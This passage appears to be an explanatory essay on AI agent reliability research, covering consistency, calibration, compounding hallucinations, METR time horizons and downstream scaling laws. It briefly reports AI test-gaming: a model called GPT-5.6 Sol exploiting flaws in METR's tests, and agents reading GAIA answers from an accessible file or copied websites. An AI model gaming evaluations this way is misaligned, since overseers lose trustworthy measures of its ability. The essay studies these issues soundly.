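A model that declines fewer questions can also be more useful, even if it gives more wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. A larger one answers 75 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 5. The larger model is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

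The mistakes on easy items are harder to explain away. But the study tested no GPT model after GPT-4, so it cannot show whether later ones still make these mistakes.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 later models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser's group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

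Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time. It calculated twelve measures from the results.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | Modest for all models |
| Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | Fairly high |
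| Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | Lower than action mix |
| Resource consistency | Whether cost and time stay stable | Varies widely, especially on GAIA |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | Near the maximum for most models |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy kept when formats change | Near the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | Differs greatly between models |
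| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Better on τ-bench |
| Compliance | How often the agent obeys its constraints | Clearly better in recent models |
| Harm severity | How serious the violations are | Mostly low to moderate |

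The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. The group reports safety (the last two rows) separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The Princeton group's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The tracker has no results for models released after mid-2026.

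The accuracy and reliability trends are not in comparable units, which weakens the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents on the tracker range from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Robustness and outcome consistency have little room to rise, because even the least accurate agent scores high on both. It scores 0.92 for robustness because that measure compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its own normal accuracy. It scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, partly because repeated failure counts as consistent.

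The Brier score partly tracks accuracy. It is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports complete certainty of success therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. For these reasons, the individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

The group also corrected an error in the first draft's consistency formula, which gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. In *New Paper*, a post about that draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency scores of 30 to 75 per cent, which amount to the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in a folder they could open or from websites that had copied the test, and they blocked these routes before the final version.

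Even with the corrected formula, five runs give a rough estimate that tends to be slightly too high. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time in the long run should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure, and its expected score is 0.2.

### Which measures improve with size?

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often did not, and smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of tackling a task. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so the comparison relies on product tiers, such as Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, which also differ in training.

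Part of the consistency result could come from the way consistency is calculated. An agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.55 for an agent that is right 12.9 per cent of the time, but only 0.07 for one that is right 62.8 per cent of the time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9 per cent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the three agents with the best overall reliability. A small model can therefore look consistent because it nearly always fails, and lose that advantage as it improves.

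Accuracy does not explain all the differences in consistency. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it 62.8 per cent accuracy on GAIA and a combined consistency score of 0.61, which covers outcomes, actions and resources. Another agent is less accurate, at 54.7 per cent, but more consistent, at 0.78. GPT-5.5 has a much higher consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, where the tasks allow fewer possible actions.

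The test conditions also differed between models. The researchers set temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero where they could. Users can't change it on reasoning models, so these ran on their companies' default settings. That may have made them look less consistent, although the researchers still found them more reliable overall than models without reasoning. There is good evidence that larger and newer models do not automatically become consistent, but weaker evidence that size itself makes them inconsistent.

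### Can an agent tell when it is wrong?

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They grouped the ratings into bands and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here N is the total number of tasks, n_b is the number in band b, y_b is the share of those on which the agent succeeded, and c_b is its average confidence in them. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on every task but succeeds on 55 per cent scores 0.65.

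On Princeton's tracker, calibration ranges from 0.36 for the least accurate agent to 0.93 for the most reliable agent overall. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, however, every agent was badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat.

An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its ratings which answers to check. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 means its ratings are no better than guesses. The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80.0 per cent of tasks and scored 0.54, the same as an agent that completed 27.9 per cent.

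Low discrimination matters if a company wants to let an agent act alone when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. On τ-bench, this approach would have been no better than choosing cases at random for most of the models, and only modestly better for Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Recent models give better estimates of how often they fail than the models in the *Nature* study did, but users of many recent models still can't tell from a model's confidence when it fails.

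Checking an agent's work for internal consistency may not help much either. In *SCIRIGOR*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested 11 combinations of agent and model on data analyses from published research. The agents' written conclusions agreed with their own numerical results 91.8 per cent of the time when those results were right and 91.0 per cent of the time when they were wrong, so a reader who compared only the conclusions with the results would have had almost no sign of an error.

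High enough accuracy could make these problems unimportant, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that their reliability trend would reach 100 per cent in about three years if it continued in a straight line. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. Their two years of data cannot test that prediction. The accuracy required also depends on the use, since a programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is wrong one time in ten.

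### Errors that build up within an answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) makes the stronger claim that hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models make, build up faster within the answers of larger models. Eleven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families each wrote long factual answers. Anthropic's Claude split these answers into claims and checked each claim against evidence, usually by searching the web. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate the error rate at the start and end of an answer, allowing for some answers being harder than others.

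The table shows the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, a set of 401 prompts on many subjects. The final error rate is calculated from the starting rate and the relative rise. The last column shows how much the odds of an error (the ratio of wrong claims to right ones) grow from the start of an answer to its end.

| Parameters | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Relative rise | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
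|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 18.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 86.6% | 22.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 96.6% | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82.1% | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 152.8% | 17.0 | 3.1 |

The relative rise in error rate is eleven times larger for the largest model than for the smallest, but the largest model is more accurate throughout. Its error rate at the end of an answer is lower than that of the two smallest models at the start.

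The relative rise is a poor way to compare these models because it depends heavily on the starting rate. An error rate of 63.0 per cent can rise by at most 59 per cent. If the odds of an error doubled in both the smallest and largest models, the relative rise would be 23 per cent for the smallest and 80 per cent for the largest. The rise in percentage points peaks at 4 billion parameters, while the rise in odds grows up to that size and then fluctuates. The smallest model does deteriorate less than the others, but the deterioration does not grow steadily with model size beyond 4 billion parameters.

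The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in deterioration, has the same weakness. It comes from FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies. The error rate rose by 5.8 per cent in relative terms for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 229.6 per cent for the one with 32 billion. But the smaller model began with an error rate of 90.1 per cent, which left it little room to get worse, while the larger one began at 13.8 per cent.

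Errors become more frequent towards the end of an answer in nearly every model. This may be because the model builds on its own mistakes, or because writers put the best-known facts first. A biography, for example, usually opens with a person's occupation and mentions minor awards later. The fitted curve does not adjust for how obscure each claim is.

To look for mistakes that lead to further mistakes, Chakrabarti compared claims that follow an unsupported claim with those that follow a supported one, using only answers that contained both kinds. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 80 per cent of claims after an error were also wrong, against 74 per cent after a correct claim. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 50 and 29 per cent. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The odds ratio rose from about 1.4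 to 2.4, with nearly all of that increase between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

Chakrabarti also tried to show that one error causes the next. While a model was writing, a larger model from the same family calculated its own probability for each possible next token. Where the two disagreed strongly, the procedure made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent across six models, which is good evidence that individual token choices affect later errors. But the larger model's probabilities guided those choices, so its knowledge may explain some of the improvement even with the average held fixed.

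The paper's findings on error detection are more worrying for users. A model's uncertainty about its next token jumped when it began its first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy, a common hallucination detection method that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, gave a signal 28 to 34 per cent weaker for the errors that directly followed than for the first one. A monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty may therefore catch the first error and miss later ones. The models all had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. Nobody has yet checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand.

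### Random errors and systematic errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The group define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random.

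Incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, can rise while a model improves. Suppose a larger model reduces the bias term from 0.30 to 0.04 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent. The larger model has less systematic error and less random error, but a larger share of its remaining error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models on academic questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more random on questions that led the models to reason for longer. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the group also compared the longer and shorter halves of the answers to each question. Errors were clearly more random in the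 longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every difficulty level, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the group trained networks of different sizes to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point on a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias again fell faster than variance.

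The group expect from these results that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments support this only for tasks with a clear right answer, and the models whose sizes are known had at most 32 billion parameters. They also point out that if developers reward the wrong behaviour in training, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and bias could then dominate.

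Random errors are easier to reduce when a user can ask again. When the group averaged o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. The errors that larger models still make on easy questions are increasingly systematic, so asking again does little to reduce them. It also does little to help when an agent has already taken an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's booking.

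## Do small gains in accuracy add up over long tasks?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps is then p^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can finish at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
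|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above, and the tasks an agent can finish are about ten times longer. The gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. A test of single steps would therefore show progress slowing almost to a stop, even as the tasks an agent could finish kept getting longer.

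The formula leaves out the compute needed to reduce errors. If ten times the compute halves the error rate, it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Going from 69 steps to 138 then takes ten times the original compute, and reaching 276 takes a hundred times. Length grows much faster than accuracy in this example, but each extra step still takes more compute than the last. Whether the larger model is worth its price depends on how much more a customer will pay for a task twice as long.

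### Long sums with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) made this argument and then tested how far real models depart from it. To measure execution, the carrying out of a plan, separately from planning and knowledge, the researchers supplied the model with both the plan and the knowledge. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that gave each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan was a single word, named by the researchers in each turn, whose number the model had to look up and add to a running total.

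All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell quickly after that, even though no turn was harder than the first. Within 15 turns, the best of them, the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had a less than 50 per cent chance of giving the correct total. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 per cent.

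Larger models lasted longer in both families tested, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The task required no knowledge from outside the prompt, so a larger store of facts can't explain the benefit. Taking a majority vote among several answers from one model did not produce the same benefit. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from size were diminishing, but they declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

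### When a model's own mistakes are in the prompt

Accuracy might fall over many turns because the conversation gets long or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate the two, the group rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the record of earlier totals contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so size largely solved the problem of length. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the record rose, and larger models were no less affected. The group call this self-conditioning. Pre-training is a likely cause, because it trains a model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more of them. Chakrabarti found that errors cluster in a similar way within single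 answers.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. At turn 100, they were as accurate when all the earlier totals in the record were wrong as when all were correct. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern of earlier answers. They also worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

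The group also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could add no more than six when it had to answer at once. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, could add more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the compounding formula, Gemini was 99.81 per cent accurate per step and GPT-5 99.99 per cent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points accounts for an 18-fold difference in length.

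That conversion is only a rough guide, since a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. The task also has one correct plan and no way to undo a mistake, while real agents choose among many actions and can sometimes undo one.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

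log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks on which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success, where log₂(human time) = α/β. It describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent takes. Agents usually finish tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

Kwa's group found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same rate for the whole period. But it found faster doubling among recent models, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

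The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates, with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
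| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the set contains few long tasks. In January 2026 only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating added to the uncertainty in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's horizon at about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 if they are left out and over 270 if they count as successes, but METR endorsed none of these numbers.

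METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

Horizons at 80 per cent success are much shorter than those at 50 per cent. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent (relayed by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). If Opus 4.6 had the same ratio between the two, its 80 per cent horizon would be a little over two hours. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so models reach a given task length later at the higher standard, but their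 progress is not obviously slower.

However, the same proportional increase in the horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

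### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/T)

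T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of T, the 90 per cent horizon is about a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord made no formal comparison, but by eye this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. It predicts that a model's 80 per cent horizon will be 0.32 of its 50 per cent horizon. The ratio was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.18 for GPT-5, which is further from the prediction. But these ratios can shift when METR's figures change. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that by March 2026 METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were roughly 55 minutes for the 50 per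 cent horizon and 20 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, a ratio of 0.36, which is above the prediction.

People did not fit the half-life model. They succeeded on about 50 per cent of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model predicts 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20 per cent. They may be better at recovering from mistakes. The pattern could also come from mixing people of different ability.

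In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The change matters most for high reliability, as a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent shows.

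| Required success | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times longer. The data are not sufficient to show which curve is right. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. These horizons, which Ord calls "deeply uncertain", are the ones that matter for an agent working without supervision.

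### Why a single error rate is not enough

A falling hazard rate does not necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. Average success is 56 per cent on two-hour tasks and 41 per cent on four-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same constant for all tasks, success on four-hour tasks would be 31 per cent (0.56 squared). The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because the long tasks that agents finish are mostly the easier ones.

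Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even rising hazard within each task. The way failures cluster suggests that tasks differ considerably in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every task, it would have had mixed results on most of them. Retrying therefore would not help on many tasks near an agent's 50 per cent horizon.

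Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of calculations, each multiplying the previous result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87.1% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 71.6% when the same chain continued to 48 steps. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain was extended from 48 steps to 96.

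Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the second half as a new problem, its error rate returned to its level on a short task. So reasoning does not remove every problem caused by length, even if it eliminated self-conditioning in Sinha's experiment. Both studies used artificial arithmetic, and Zhao's models were small by the standards of late 2026.

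Correcting mistakes lets an agent complete longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1 per cent of steps end up wrong, so the longest task it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. If its checking also spoils one correct step in 200, that length drops to about 116. This is a real risk, since prompting models to reconsider can turn right answers into wrong ones, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes.

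METR's time horizons already account for mistakes that an agent fixes during a run. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so many mistakes only delay it, but other actions can't be undone. Two tasks with the same number of steps and the same error rate can therefore have very different chances of success.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

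The November update included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' internal data suggest much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI and Google data on AI's performance in internal use. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's.

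Those ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real research work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

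### How much of the trend comes from model size?

METR plots horizons against release dates, not parameters or compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, developers changed model size, training data, post-training, tools and the amount of reasoning. The leading companies do not publish parameter counts. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better tool use. Any of these improvements could come from a larger model or better training.

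Larger models can complete longer tasks when little else changes, as Sinha's comparisons within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families show. But the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which have the same number of parameters, was larger than any difference between sizes in that study. That difference came from reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning.

The timing of the trend doesn't isolate the effect of model size either. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that. By then, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but neither change had brought a very large jump.

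The growth in time horizons is therefore strong evidence that AI progress on software tasks has not stalled, but weak evidence about what scaling alone can do. To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to test models of several sizes on METR's tasks, all with the same post-training and tools.

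## Can loss curves predict what a larger model will be able to do?

Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from much smaller runs, sometimes to within a fraction of a per cent, but they would rather know what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers measure this with tests called downstream tasks, and a formula that predicts scores on these tasks from loss or compute is called a downstream scaling law. These laws are much less reliable than the laws for loss, because a task score depends on a small part of what the model has learned and on how the test is scored.

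### How a smooth loss can hide a jump

Suppose each answer on a test is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right, a rule known as exact match. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table shows five hypothetical models, each larger than the last. Each model samples tokens from its own predicted probabilities, so its loss per token on the answers is −ln p.

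| Model | Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by ten points at every step and the loss falls smoothly, but exact match stays below 3 per cent for the first three models and then climbs to 35 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score 0 or 1, and a researcher might conclude that they lacked the ability. With 10,000 questions, the researcher would expect about 10, 60 and 280 right answers from the first three models and could anticipate the rise.

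Averaging can also hide a jump. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) points out that any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss stays smooth. If long division accounts for one training token in a million, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a chart.

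Scores can also stay flat while a model improves. On a multiple-choice test, a model usually gets the mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises from 10 to 30 per cent while a wrong option stays at 40, the score doesn't change.

### Emergence and inverse scaling

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did well, and called these emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure can create such jumps, as exact match does in the table. Later work found that a better measure smooths out some jumps but not all. Even a jump that can be smoothed out matters to a user who needs the whole answer to be right. A smoother measure mainly helps forecasters, and only if they think of it before the larger model exists.

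Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and published the results in 2023. The same year, Wei and colleagues reported U-shaped scaling, in which scores fall and then recover at larger sizes. For example, suppose a user asks a model to end the proverb "a stitch in time saves" with the word "ten". A small model that hasn't learned the proverb may write "ten". A larger one that has learned it writes "nine", and an even larger one may follow the instruction despite having learned the proverb.

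A falling trend is therefore no safer to extrapolate than a flat one. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* noted that researchers had no reliable way to tell whether an undesirable behaviour that worsens with scale would later improve.

### How often do task scores follow a formula?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable downstream scaling. They checked how many followed a simple curve of the kind

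score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x measures the model's loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough to fit. The other 28 got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend or improved in a sudden breakthrough.

The figure of 39 per cent is easy to misread because a task with a breakthrough improves with scale but still fails the test, since its curve is hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The tasks were those the earlier study had used, and the percentage would change with a different set.

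More worryingly, small changes in method altered the trend itself. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three scaled differently. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which had used more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The choice of held-out text also mattered. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, one training set looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

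Loss predicts scores better when the training data stay the same. Models that reach the same pre-training loss with different numbers of parameters and tokens tend to get similar scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that this holds across architectures and even tokenizers if the pre-training data are fixed. This fits the earlier finding that a model's data determines which loss-to-loss curve it follows, while its size determines how far along the curve it gets. Most companies change their data between model generations and so lose much of this predictive advantage.

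Forecasts of loss also depend on the method used. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared ways of choosing small training runs and ways of extrapolating from them to 20 times the compute, using simulations built from thousands of saved models. No combination was best for both language models and image-caption models. *ScAn-Bench* excluded task scores as too unpredictable.

### What a training budget can buy

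A developer may only need to know how high a score others have reached with the same budget, not exactly what score a model will get. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this from about 5,000 existing test results, mostly from a public leaderboard of downloadable models, and their own tests of some 2,400 further models. The models date from 2022 to March 2026, and most had been through post-training, often by people other than the original developer.

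For each test, the group estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. They used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a few freak results could distort the maximum. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the pre-training compute, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and y₀ and y₀ + L are the curve's lower and upper limits. The fitting procedure penalises underestimates 49 times as heavily as overestimates, so that the curve lies near the top of the data.

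The table gives the boundary at 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times the compute that went into Chinchilla.

| Test | Content | Attainable score | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
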